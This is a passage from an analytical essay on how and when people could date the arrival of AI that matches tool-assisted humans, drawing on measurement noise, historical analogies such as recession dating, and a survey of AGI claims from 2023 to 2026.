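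The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic took about a year to become public. If Anthropic's version of the index is about as noisy as Epoch's, a near-doubling of pace should be distinguishable from noise after about three months. Much of the remaining delay arose because outsiders could not see unreleased models. According to The Indian Express, METR saw three that had finished training between July and October. thezvi points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with the Mythos models, and then continued at its old pace.

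In the technical document for its model Haiku 5.5, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times. According to Infobae, METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because it included the newer models. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, part of the apparent acceleration is a return to the normal pace, which only several more years of scores could show.

Noise can also make people announce arrival too early. Suppose a skilled person now adds 8 points to a machine's score, and this contribution falls by 2 points a year, reaching zero after four years. A test too noisy to detect a contribution smaller than 3 points would stop detecting it after two and a half years, 18 months too soon. People looking back with results from a larger test would then move the date later.

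### Abilities that nobody has tried

An AI system may be able to do a task before anyone finds the right way to prompt it. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) gave a version of GPT-3 a set of arithmetic word problems, and it solved 18% of them. When they added the words "Let's think step by step", the same model solved 79%. The model could already solve most of the problems, but anyone who tested it only in the ordinary way would have concluded that it couldn't.

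Cotra expects a delay because nobody would bother to hand research over to AIs that can only just do it. Suppose a laboratory makes 100 units of progress a month with people and AIs together, and its AIs could make 2 units alone. If the laboratory sent the people home for a month to find this out, it would lose 98 units of progress. Once the AIs could make 95 units alone, it would lose only 5. The first laboratory to run such a trial will therefore probably discover that its AIs passed adequacy long before.

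This argument is weaker for arrival, because employers could then save wages without losing output. That gives managers a reason, absent at adequacy, to try doing without people. They won't know in advance that output won't fall, though, and some will keep people for legal reasons or out of caution.

Testers can also choose a measure that hides progress. Steve Newman, who writes about AI, proposed tracking the percentage of current issues on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that are solved by AI instead of people. Cotra and Narayanan discuss his proposal in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation published in April 2025. As with the chart-making task that Epoch AI dropped from its tests, this measure would miss what AI had already mastered, because programmers would start using AI for those issues themselves.

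Researchers can correct some of these mistakes later if developers keep their old models. A team in 2036 could give a model from 2033 better instructions and find that it already matched tool-assisted humans. Whether arrival dates from 2033 or 2036 depends on whether the instructions count as part of the machine. If nobody in 2033 had those instructions, 2036 is the fairer date, because nobody could have got that performance from the model in 2033.

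### Importance that depends on later events

Better measurement can't remove every need for hindsight. In the 1960s, the philosopher Arthur Danto described *narrative sentences*, which describe an event by referring to a later one. "The Thirty Years' War began in 1618" is an example. Danto imagined a perfect chronicler who knows everything that happens as it happens and writes it down at once. In May 1618, this chronicler could have recorded that Protestant nobles in Prague had thrown two of the emperor's governors out of a castle window, but not that the Thirty Years' War had begun, because nobody yet knew that the fighting would last until 1648.

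The first powered flights are a similar case. On 17 December 1903, the Wright brothers flew their aircraft four times near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, covering 852 feet in 59 seconds on the longest flight. The aircraft was dangerous, hard to control and of no practical use. People date the invention of the aeroplane to that day largely because the same line of work soon led to aircraft that armies and businesses could use. If today's language models lead to much more capable machines, people may likewise decide that some unreliable early system was the first AGI. That system may get little attention if researchers abandon language models for another method.

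This account explains well how people might come to agree on "the first AGI", but it has less to do with whether machines match tool-assisted humans. How much people added to a machine's work in March 2033 doesn't depend on anything that happens in 2040. The witnesses at Kitty Hawk couldn't know how much the flight would matter, but they didn't need hindsight to know that a machine had carried a man into the air under its own power. They watched it happen, and one of them took a photograph.

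Whether people have stopped contributing *for good* depends on later events. Suppose they add nothing in 2033, but in 2034 someone finds a better way of working with the machines and adds three points again. Anyone who announced in 2033 that human contribution had ended would have been wrong, even though the evidence available then was sound. The competing dates for when human help stopped being useful in chess all carry this risk.

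### Effects that come years later

Many people will judge AI by its effect on jobs and output, which may come long after the ability does. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882, but according to the economic historian Paul David, electric motors still supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories at the end of the century. Their share reached half in about 1920.

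Cotra expects a similar delay before AI has replaced people in every job. The most cautious users, in medicine, law and other regulated fields, will determine when that happens. She is more concerned with where the first drastic consequences will appear, especially from harmful uses, which regulation and customers' preferences would do less to slow. Employment figures would be a poor guide to those consequences.

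Employment could also fall before arrival. An employer who expects AI to improve may stop hiring before AI can do the work. AI that makes each translator twice as fast may halve the number of translators, while clients still depend on those who remain. A historian who dated arrival by job losses would then date it too early.

### How economists date a recession

Economists regularly date gradual events after they happen. A committee at the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research organisation, decides when US recessions began and ended. It defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. An extreme result on one of these criteria can make up for a weaker one on another, so in 2020 the committee counted a decline of only two months as a recession because it was so deep and widespread.

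The committee examines monthly figures such as employment, personal income, consumer spending and industrial production, with no fixed formula for weighing them. It names the month when economic activity peaked and, later, the month when it reached its lowest point, the trough. It waits to announce each turning point until it is confident that the turning point has happened and that it can date it accurately.

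| Turning point | Month | Announced | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | July 1990 | April 1991 | 9 months |
| Trough | March 1991 | December 1992 | 21 months |
| Peak | March 2001 | November 2001 | 8 months |
| Trough | November 2001 | July 2003 | 20 months |
| Peak | December 2007 | December 2008 | 12 months |
| Trough | June 2009 | September 2010 | 15 months |
| Peak | February 2020 | June 2020 | 4 months |
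| Trough | April 2020 | July 2021 | 15 months |

The committee took about eight months on average to announce these peaks and almost 18 months to announce the troughs. It was quickest in 2020, when the fall was steepest. Its longest delay was in announcing that a recession had ended in March 1991. The announcement came in December 1992, seven weeks after George H. W. Bush lost a presidential election in which the weak economy was a main issue.

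Recession troughs take longer to identify than peaks because recoveries often begin slowly, and a further fall might show that the recession had never ended. A month is the low point only if activity doesn't go lower afterwards, so "the economy reached its trough in March 1991" is what Danto called a narrative sentence, one that describes an event by reference to later events.

The end of human contribution would probably resemble the trough of a recession, since it is likely to be gradual and people will ask whether it is permanent. A committee dating AI's arrival would have to decide how small a contribution counts as zero, on how many tasks, and for how long. If it required a year without reversal, it would announce arrival at least a year late. It would also have much worse data than a committee dating recessions, because the US government publishes employment figures every month, but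 nobody regularly publishes figures on how much people add to the work of machines.

The committee can name a month because people accept its rules, but the answer depends on which rules are used. Many journalists define a recession as two successive quarters of falling output, and by that definition the United States had no recession in 2001. People can also know that something has happened before it has an official date. By December 2008, the investment bank Lehman Brothers had been bankrupt for more than two months, and most Americans already knew that the economy was in trouble.

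### Whether people could see it coming

People recognise some thresholds immediately. When Deep Blue won the last game of its 1997 match against Kasparov, spectators knew the result at once, because the two sides had arranged the contest and agreed on its rules beforehand. Regular tests of how much humans still contribute could also make arrival easier to recognise and give advance warning of it.

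Suppose clients accept 80% of a firm's projects when people and AI do them together and 60% when AI does them alone. If the gap is closing by 10 points a year, the firm can expect the AI to catch up in about two years. To confirm that it has, the firm would need about 1,000 projects of each kind, enough to rule out a shortfall of more than five points by the statistical standards used earlier for contracts. A large consultancy could complete that many within a year, but a small one would need longer.

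Cotra and Narayanan disagreed in 2025 about how much warning there would be. Narayanan expected AI to progress continuously, and thought that if people had no early warning, it would most likely be because they hadn't done enough of the right kinds of measurement. He argued that continuity is partly a choice, because frequent testing turns one large surprise into several small ones. He also thought it would be hard to make policy without assuming continuity, and compared calling for burdensome precautions against a danger with no measurable sign to preparing for aliens who might land tomorrow.

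Cotra worried that the first test might come too late. She imagined a 2027 trial in which researchers found that AI could already talk high-school students through making smallpox, and wished they had restricted the models two years earlier. She also thought AI companies might use their best systems mainly to speed up their own research and put little effort into products. The gaps in AI's abilities might then close all at once inside a company, and outsiders would encounter a flexible, general system without having seen weaker versions. Narayanan thought this unlikely because he believed AI can learn much of what it needs only through use in the real world.

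Cotra and Narayanan agreed that it would help if outsiders could see a company's internal trials and records of how its staff used AI. Cotra asked Narayanan to imagine that outsiders with this access saw AI rapidly taking over broad decisions, leading teams and moving large sums of money. Narayanan, who strongly supported such access, said this would substantially change his views about how suddenly the effects might reach everyone else.

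METR's weeks at Anthropic in 2026 were a partial version of this, and the result gives some support to both Cotra and Narayanan. As Cotra feared, research inside a company had sped up more than well-informed outsiders expected. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that outsiders find it hard to judge the pace because most research happens within the leading companies. But the review also came close to the gradual warning Narayanan hoped for. The reviewers found the acceleration when the pace had about doubled, not after an explosion, and Anthropic had arranged the review because it expected progress to keep accelerating.

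Such a review still depends on a company's consent and on reviewers who know what to look for. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team, even though the team had the internal data. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated research for overlooking a substantial acceleration before AI could do all of the research. People who watch only for full automation could miss most of the change that leads to it.

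### A story without a date

Even in hindsight, people may be able to explain a change without establishing when it happened. They usually attribute the acceleration of 2024 to the introduction of reasoning models. But OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, five months after Epoch's best estimate of when the acceleration began and more than three weeks after the end of its 90% interval.

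The mismatch has led people to look for other causes. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong discussion of METR's time horizons, finds a similar break in February or March 2024 and notes that several models without built-in reasoning were already on the faster trend. It also considers training on human feedback, but OpenAI was already using that in 2022, too early to explain a break in 2024. Epoch AI points out that developers made several changes within a few months of each other, including using more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and giving models more computing power to work out each answer.

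Epoch's September 2026 analysis treats reasoning models as a separate group instead of searching for a break, so its faster trend starts with o1-mini in September 2024. The two analyses use versions of the same index and start the faster trend five months apart, but they find nearly the same acceleration. Either is enough to tell whether AI was progressing faster in 2025 than in 2023.

Later experiments can reopen a seemingly settled date. Samuel Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, built an aircraft that crashed on both attempts to fly in late 1903, the second nine days before the Wright brothers succeeded. In 1914 Glenn Curtiss, who was fighting the Wrights over patents, made extensive changes to Langley's machine and got it briefly into the air. The Smithsonian then displayed it as the first aeroplane *capable* of sustained flight with a person aboard, and did not withdraw the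 claim until 1942. A researcher who gets an old AI model to pass a test with software written years later will have to answer the same objection that the Wrights' supporters made, that the original had not succeeded.

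## Claims that AI has already arrived

Since 2023, some researchers, economists and company heads have announced that AGI already exists, each time pointing to a newer and stronger system. None of them compared AI working alone with people who use AI. A claim can therefore be correct under its author's definition of AGI even if AI is still years from matching tool-assisted humans.

### First impressions of GPT-4 and o3

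In October 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, published an essay in the magazine Noema called *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They applied the term to language models such as GPT-4, which they called general because one system could handle many topics, tasks and languages and could follow new instructions. They expected people to look back on these flawed models as the first AGI, much as people now regard ENIAC, built in 1945, as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

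With enough memory, a slow general-purpose computer such as ENIAC can in principle run any program that its faster successors can, but a language model that fails at a task may keep failing however long it runs. In a discussion below Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran doubts that Turing would have applied his idea of a universal computing machine to intelligence. GPT-4 was broad, but METR later put its time horizon at about four minutes.

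On 16 April 2025, the day OpenAI released o3, Tyler Cowen claimed that it was AGI. He didn't define AGI, but told readers to ask o3 a lot of questions and then consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. He dismissed benchmarks, saying he knew AGI when he saw it. People can recognise clear cases that way, but a case isn't clear when well-informed people look at the same system and disagree. Good answers to questions are also weak evidence that a system can handle projects that take days.

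Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who writes about using AI, was more cautious that week. In a passage reproduced by Willison (2025), Mollick said he didn't know whether o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 were AGI, and suggested the name "Jagged AGI". He thought they were superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but "unreliable enough that human expertise is often needed" to tell where they could be trusted. If he was right, o3 didn't match a person using it, because the person improved the result by keeping it away from work it would get wrong.

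### Claude Opus 4.5 and self-sufficient AI

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, made the next prominent claim, saying that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met the definition in OpenAI's charter. Ajeya Cotra replied on Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that Opus 4.5 still could not do some useful things that people do, such as run a vending machine at a profit. She doubted that better prompts would fix this. She thought AI agents did worse than people on long, open-ended projects because they were worse at learning on the job and using long-term memory flexibly.

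Cotra had little interest in arguing about the word "AGI", since developers had clearly built things that were "pretty general and pretty intelligent". She proposed forecasting a different milestone, a *self-sufficient AI population*. This is a set of AI systems, with the chips, power stations, factories and robots that support them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The AIs would have to repair the power grid, mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch them into chips and find new materials when the old ones ran out. Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. She expected many people who say AGI is already here to find that forecast absurd. She saw this as a reason to use the milestone, because it exposes a disagreement that the term "AGI" hides.

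Self-sufficiency corresponds to what Cotra calls adequacy, applied to everything AI needs to exist. AIs are self-sufficient if they can manage without people, even if people still contribute. Suppose people and AIs together can double the number of AI systems each year, while AIs alone could increase it by only 1% a year. The AIs would be self-sufficient, although output would collapse without the people. Self-sufficiency could therefore come before AI matches tool-assisted humans at every cognitive task. It could also come long afterwards, because it requires robots and companies would have to install AI throughout the supply chain. Cotra expects that installation to take no more than a couple of years once the abilities exist.

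The milestone is easier to picture than AGI, but nobody can test it directly. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AIs do most of the research, robots do much of the physical work, and people can't tell how replaceable the remaining human workers are.

### The argument in Nature

The most careful case that AGI exists appeared in Nature in February 2026. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work in philosophy, linguistics and computer science, argue roughly as follows:

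1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, with breadth across many fields and real depth within them.
2. Individual humans have general intelligence.
3. It therefore can't require perfection, mastery of every task or superhuman ability, since individual humans lack all of these. It doesn't require a humanlike mind either.
4. We judge whether other people have it by their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, and we should judge machines in the same way.
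5. Judged in this way, current language models do at least as well as people whom we readily call generally intelligent.
6. So current language models have general intelligence.

For the fifth step, Chen and his colleagues sort the evidence into three levels, as Erika Johnson explains in an article for the University of California. The lowest is adequate conversation and basic literacy, as in a Turing test. The expert level includes gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They say that the best models have reached the first two levels, and that we don't require people to reach the third. They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but argue that we can still recognise clear cases, such as that humans have general intelligence and a pocket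 calculator doesn't.

Philosophers disputed most of these steps in the discussion on Daily Nous. Tim Maudlin rejected the fourth by imagining an enormous look-up table that pairs every possible typed input with a good reply. The table would behave just like an intelligent person, but nobody would call it intelligent. He argued that we infer intelligence from a person's behaviour partly because we know she has a human brain. In his analogy, a quick look at an apple is normally enough to tell that it grew on a tree, but not if we know that many people have been making convincing fakes.

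Maudlin's argument is a serious problem for anyone who wants to show that machines are intelligent. It doesn't affect whether machines match tool-assisted humans, because that depends only on how well they perform. A look-up table that did every task as well as the best specialist with the best tools would meet that standard without being intelligent.

Daniel Story found an inconsistency between the first step and a later reply. Chen and his colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but they call it anthropocentric to object that some of those tasks need a body. They point out that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Story is right that they can't use humans as the standard and also reject an objection for doing the same. The problem disappears if "cognitive" covers only what a person could do through a screen and a keyboard,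 as in Turing's test.

Another commenter, Will Conner, thought that general intelligence might require a system to form its own goals in new situations. The article replies that the Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent even if it spoke only when consulted. That seems fair for most set tasks, since a machine that waits for instructions can still draft a contract as well as a lawyer. It works less well for jobs that include noticing what needs doing. A system that only carries out requests can't do what a lawyer does when she realises that her client needs a different contract.

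Models also produce false statements that sound confident, and Chen and his colleagues reply that people misremember too. A commenter on Daily Nous answered that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her knowledge is thin, whereas nobody can predict a model's mistakes. This matters for the comparison with tool-assisted people because a firm that doesn't know in advance which of a machine's answers are doubtful needs a person to check all of them, instead of only the doubtful ones, and that person improves the result as long as the checking catches errors.

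### One person or every specialist

The Nature argument depends on comparing a machine with one person at a time. Suppose there are ten specialists, one for each of ten fields, who each score 90 in their own field and 20 in the other nine, for an average of 27. A machine that scores 70 in every field is much broader than any of them, so if they are generally intelligent, there is a good case that it is too. But in each field, the specialist still outscores it by 20 points.

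If the specialists can use the machine, each can score at least 70 outside her own field by accepting its answers, and perhaps 95 within it. The machine would then trail the specialist in each of the ten fields by 25 points. The argument in Nature could therefore be sound even if machines fell short of tool-assisted humans in every field.

Chen says that debates about AGI often confuse general intelligence with superintelligence, and that nobody should expect a machine to solve every problem when no individual human can. But a machine that matched the best tool-assisted specialist in every field would far exceed any individual human. Arrival in this report's sense therefore requires a breadth of ability that Chen rightly doesn't demand of general intelligence. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the article, objects that the article slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". This matters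 because many readers take "AGI" to mean machines that could replace most workers, and the article doesn't try to show that such machines exist.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) raises a more technical doubt about inferring generality from good results. It measures generality as expected performance on a particular distribution of tasks, meaning which tasks come up and how often. Suppose a model succeeds at 95% of short questions and 20% of long projects. Its overall success rate is 87.5% if nine tasks in ten are short questions, but 27.5% if nine in ten are long projects, so its measured generality depends on the distribution chosen. The paper concludes that AGI timelines have no formal meaning unless someone specifies the distribution.

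That is a good reason to distrust a single score for general ability, but it applies less to the claim that AI matches tool-assisted humans at every cognitive task. Although people would still have to agree on a list of tasks, a machine that does no worse than those humans at each one also does no worse on average, however often each task comes up.

### GPT-6 Astra and the missing definition

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was not unreasonable to feel that "we are now in the AGI era". He expected that in a couple of years people would decide AGI had been created around this time, perhaps with this model. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote a few days later that "AGI has arrived". Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) notes that Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI, so both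 men had a commercial interest in the claim.

Neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) reads Brockman's remark as a claim about history that would become obvious only in retrospect. The remark is therefore hard to refute now, because it depends on what people later make of the model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

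The AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, tried to supply the missing tests in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compares Astra's results with the many tests that researchers have proposed since Turing. Its evidence on the imitation game and the Lovelace test, in which a machine has to create something its designers can't explain, comes from earlier GPT models. The paper also includes tests that need a body, such as Wozniak's coffee test, and a list of ten very different tasks from Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who count success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Marcus cited that list in his reply to Huang. The society found that no test for AGI was generally accepted and that nobody had tested Astra on several proposed parts of general intelligence.

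The society also gives many of Astra's benchmark scores. These set an upper limit on how much a person could improve Astra's work, though they don't measure the actual improvement. On a test marked out of 100, a person can add at most 100 minus Astra's own score.

| Test | What it involves | Astra's score | Most a person could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, with OpenAI's adapter | Unfamiliar puzzle games | 99.9% | 0.1 points |
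| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% | 2.4 points |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% | 27.4 points |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional work | 59.3% | 40.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | System administration and software engineering | 57.9% | 42.1 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Very hard academic questions | 57.2% | 42.8 points |
| AutomationBench | Business tasks that span several applications | 41.4% | 58.6 points |

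Astra nearly matches any tool-assisted human on the first two tests, because its scores are so close to the maximum that a person could add very little. The other five leave more room for improvement, AutomationBench most of all, but only scores from human-AI teams could show how much, if anything, people would add.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC-AGI-3 games require exploring, building a model of how the environment works, working out the goal, and planning how to reach it. The ARC Prize Foundation ran Astra in two set-ups. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard set-up, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning state between requests. The lower score is fairer for ranking Astra against other companies' models, but the higher one is reasonable for a comparison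 with people, since the extra software runs without human help and is effectively part of the machine.

Greg Kamradt, who heads the foundation, called Astra meaningful progress but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the organisers cautioned that closed puzzles with fixed rules don't capture the open-endedness of the real world. Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, but the people who set that baseline played without AI.

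Live Science reports that Astra scored no higher than its predecessor on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and fell in the firm's ranking for workplace tasks. When the firm revised the index a few days later, Astra tied for first, so the ranking depended on which tests the index included. OpenAI also changed some of its published figures after the launch. Two Stanford researchers suspected that the company had rerun tests under slightly different conditions to find the best score.

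Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. If "any cognitive task" is taken literally, a single example would prove him right. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected to the definitions. OpenAI now describes AGI as "generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans, at what, and with what tools.

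OpenAI also announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics that month, but a stronger internal model had produced it, and Astra only helped to check it. The AGI Society warns against crediting one system with what several have done. In a comparison with augmented humans, a company could fairly count several models as one machine if the models divided the work among themselves, but not if its staff decided which model to use for each task.

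The research firm Forrester agreed with Brockman and Huang that AGI was here, but set a much lower bar. In Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the first of four stages is AI that works effectively in one domain "under close supervision" and notices gaps in its knowledge but can't reliably fill them. Close supervision is a human contribution unless it never improves the work, so a system could meet Forrester's definition without being ready to work alone.

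### Mollick's experiments with Fable 5.2

In November 2026, Mollick considered the question again in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, this time for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. He defined AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. He concluded that Fable was "almost" AGI, and again called it jagged. His report is more useful than most such claims because he described what he had to do himself.

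Fable completed some tasks without Mollick's help. When he asked it to turn a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a games console, it worked out how the device communicated and wrote six playable games at the first attempt. It needed his help with others, such as recreating a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Its first version was accurate but joyless, and its second was a childish game about ringing bells. Fable also gave confident readings of poems without considering what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out.

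Fable also wrote a research paper on company registrations, choosing the question and finding the data. Registrations rose by an estimated 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about as much when Britain raised its fee from £12 to £50. Mollick spent less than an hour on the project, and on a first reading he thought the paper was better than he would expect from second-year PhD students. But it was not publishable. It ran to 182 pages because Fable added a new analysis in reply to every criticism and never cut anything. Fable also didn't preregister its methods (publish them before looking at the results), as Mollick had asked it to do.

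Fable also planned a business that would tell equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects. The plan would have impressed Mollick if a team of MBA students had produced it. He stopped before launching the business, but suspected that a few hours of human work a week would make it a realistic venture.

These are one expert's judgments of a few tasks that he picked himself, and he never scored the work Fable did alone against the work he did with it. Still, they show what a skilled person was adding in late 2026. In April 2025, Mollick thought people were needed to find out where AI could be trusted. By November 2026, he was mostly supplying taste, restraint and a sense of when the work was wrong for its purpose. An hour of his time could improve work that he thought would have taken people months, so his contribution may have been valuable even though it took little time. Epoch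 AI found that Fable 5.2 did not meet its standard for an employee's work, which also suggests that people still had something to add.

### The Riemann hypothesis and superintelligence

The largest claim so far came on 22 November 2026, when Elon Musk wrote that "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived" (Mint, *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’ as Meta AI chief warns*). Superintelligence usually means AI that is far better than people at nearly everything. Musk named no system and gave no evidence in the post, according to El Cronista (2026). But he was replying to a comment about the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had long failed to prove.

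Two days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released a proof that he found with Claude. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that within a day volunteers had confirmed that the statement was the right one, that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several independent programs accepted the proof. Mathematicians could agree so quickly because they had settled beforehand what would count as a proof, whereas nobody has a comparable procedure for checking a claim of superintelligence.

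The proof is very strong evidence of what AI can do in mathematics, and it came decades before the median AI researcher had expected such a result. It is also arguably the kind of discovery that Chen and his colleagues placed at their superhuman level. However, Alpöge and Claude produced it together. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that they worked for about six weeks, with Alpöge directing the search towards certain approaches and Claude proposing and developing arguments. Alpöge doesn't yet understand all of the proof, and he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

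So by the end Alpöge may have been adding very little. But one joint success can't show whether Claude would have found the right approach without him. Anthropic could test this by giving the same version of Claude the problem without his directions. A later model would be a poor test, because it might have learned the published proof in training.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave a fuller argument than Musk did. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*, he considers the proof a greater intellectual feat than the atomic bomb and concludes that AI has surpassed the intellectual difficulty of nearly every major field. He thinks only specialised knowledge, context and practical obstacles remain. But how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. A few weeks before the proof, leading models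 were still producing office work that an employee would have had to redo. Much of what people still contribute is the knowledge and context that Wang treats as details.

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, mocked Musk's claim. He pointed out that cars still can't drive themselves in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive with 20 hours of practice, and that robots can't do what an untrained eight-year-old can. "That's a rather strange kind of superintelligence", he wrote (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026). Other users replied that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and that driverless cars already carry paying passengers.

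LeCun's examples are evidence against superintelligence in the usual sense, which includes driving. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that AI matches people at cognitive tasks, because people don't drive or handle objects through a keyboard. A better reply to that claim is that a proof, however hard, is only one task.

### The claims against the stricter standard

Mollick's definition comes closest to the augmented-human standard, because experts who work at a computer already have ordinary tools, though he doesn't say whether they may use AI. Musk's claim is the only one that, if true, would mean AI has already arrived. None of the claims, taken generally, has enough evidence to show that AI meets the stricter standard.

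| Claim | System | Definition | Humans in the comparison | Against augmented humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023 | GPT-4 and its rivals | Breadth of topics, tasks and languages | Unaided, by implication | Fails: reliable only on short tasks |
| Cowen, April 2025 | o3 | None | Unspecified | Fails: people had to find out where to trust it |
| Ball, by January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | OpenAI's charter | Workers, tools unspecified | Fails: weak on long projects |
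| Chen and colleagues, February 2026 | Leading language models | Almost all cognitive tasks a human can do | Individuals, unaided | Fails: no comparison with each field's specialists |
| Brockman and Huang, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | None | Unspecified | Unproven, except perhaps on tests it has nearly mastered |
| Forrester, after Astra's launch | GPT-6 Astra | Effective in one domain under close supervision | A human supervisor | Fails: the definition assumes human help |
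| Mollick's "almost", November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | As good as most experts at most computer tasks | Experts with a computer, AI unspecified | Fails: his feedback improved the work |
| Musk, November 2026 | Unnamed | None | All humans, in the usual sense of the word | Would pass if true, but the evidence comes from a team |

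## Why disagreement about the date would last

None of these claims has ended the argument, and a stronger system might not end it either. Better tests could settle the part of the disagreement that is about what machines can do. But people also define the milestone differently, change their standards as machines improve, and draw different conclusions from the same results. Some also stand to gain or lose money depending on the answer.

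### Disputes about words

The philosopher William James described a camping trip on which his friends argued about a squirrel. A man walks round a tree while the squirrel clings to the far side of the trunk, moving so that the tree is always between them. The friends agreed about where the man and the squirrel go, but disagreed about whether the man goes round the squirrel. James answered that he does if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, and doesn't if it means passing in front of it, beside it and behind it.

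In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers offers a test for whether a dispute is only about a word. The two sides stop using the word and look for something they still disagree about. If they find it, and it was part of the original argument, the dispute wasn't only about the word. A quicker check is to ask whether they would agree on the answer once they agreed on the meaning. People who agree on what "planet" means will agree about whether Pluto is one, but people who agree on what "killed" means may still disagree about whether Oswald killed Kennedy.

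Suppose that in 2040 two historians, Maya and Tom, disagree about when AI arrived. Maya dates it to 2026 and Tom to 2035. They agree to stop using the word "arrival", along with "AGI" and "human-level", which would restart the same argument, so each has to describe what happened. Maya meant the year when machines alone first matched professionals at most set office tasks. Tom meant the year when people with AI could no longer improve on the machine's work at any task. Once they have described the two events, each of them can date both.

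| Event | Maya's date | Tom's date |
|---|---|---|
| Machines alone match professionals at most set tasks | 2026 | 2027 |
| People with AI no longer improve the machine's work at any task | 2033 | 2035 |

Maya and Tom's dates were nine years apart. Most of that gap disappeared without new evidence when they explained what they meant, and they now differ by only one year about the earlier event and two years about the later one. These remaining differences are about facts. Maya thinks the editors who checked machine-written encyclopaedias in 2034 were wasting their time, and Tom thinks they were catching errors. A trial with and without the editors could have settled that.

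The method doesn't always work neatly. "Task" and "match" are vague too, so Maya and Tom might have to ban several more words. Chalmers also accepts that some concepts may be too basic for people to restate their disagreement in simpler words. Arrival is probably not one of those concepts, because people can describe it in terms of scores and tasks.

People can also have good reasons to argue about a word. Chalmers points out that what we ought to count under a term can be a serious practical question. If a law promised retraining to everyone whose profession AI had "matched", an accountant who lost her job in 2030 would care a lot whether the courts used Maya's definition or Tom's. But she would do better to argue about who deserves retraining, because the court's choice of definition would decide that.

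### A title worth fighting over

The philosopher W. B. Gallie thought that people could keep arguing about some words even when they understood one another perfectly. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), he gave art, democracy and social justice as examples. He also imagined a bowling game in which each team has its own style. There are no official judges, so the supporters decide which team to call "the champions". Some admire speed and others accuracy, and each group tries to win the others over. They may agree about every ball bowled and still disagree about which team deserves the title.

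Gallie listed several marks of an essentially contested concept. The word for it expresses approval of an achievement. The achievement has several parts, which people can reasonably weigh differently, and its description can change with circumstances. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the word. Gallie added that the rivals must all accept the authority of an earlier example, and that their competition should help to sustain or develop what they admire in it.

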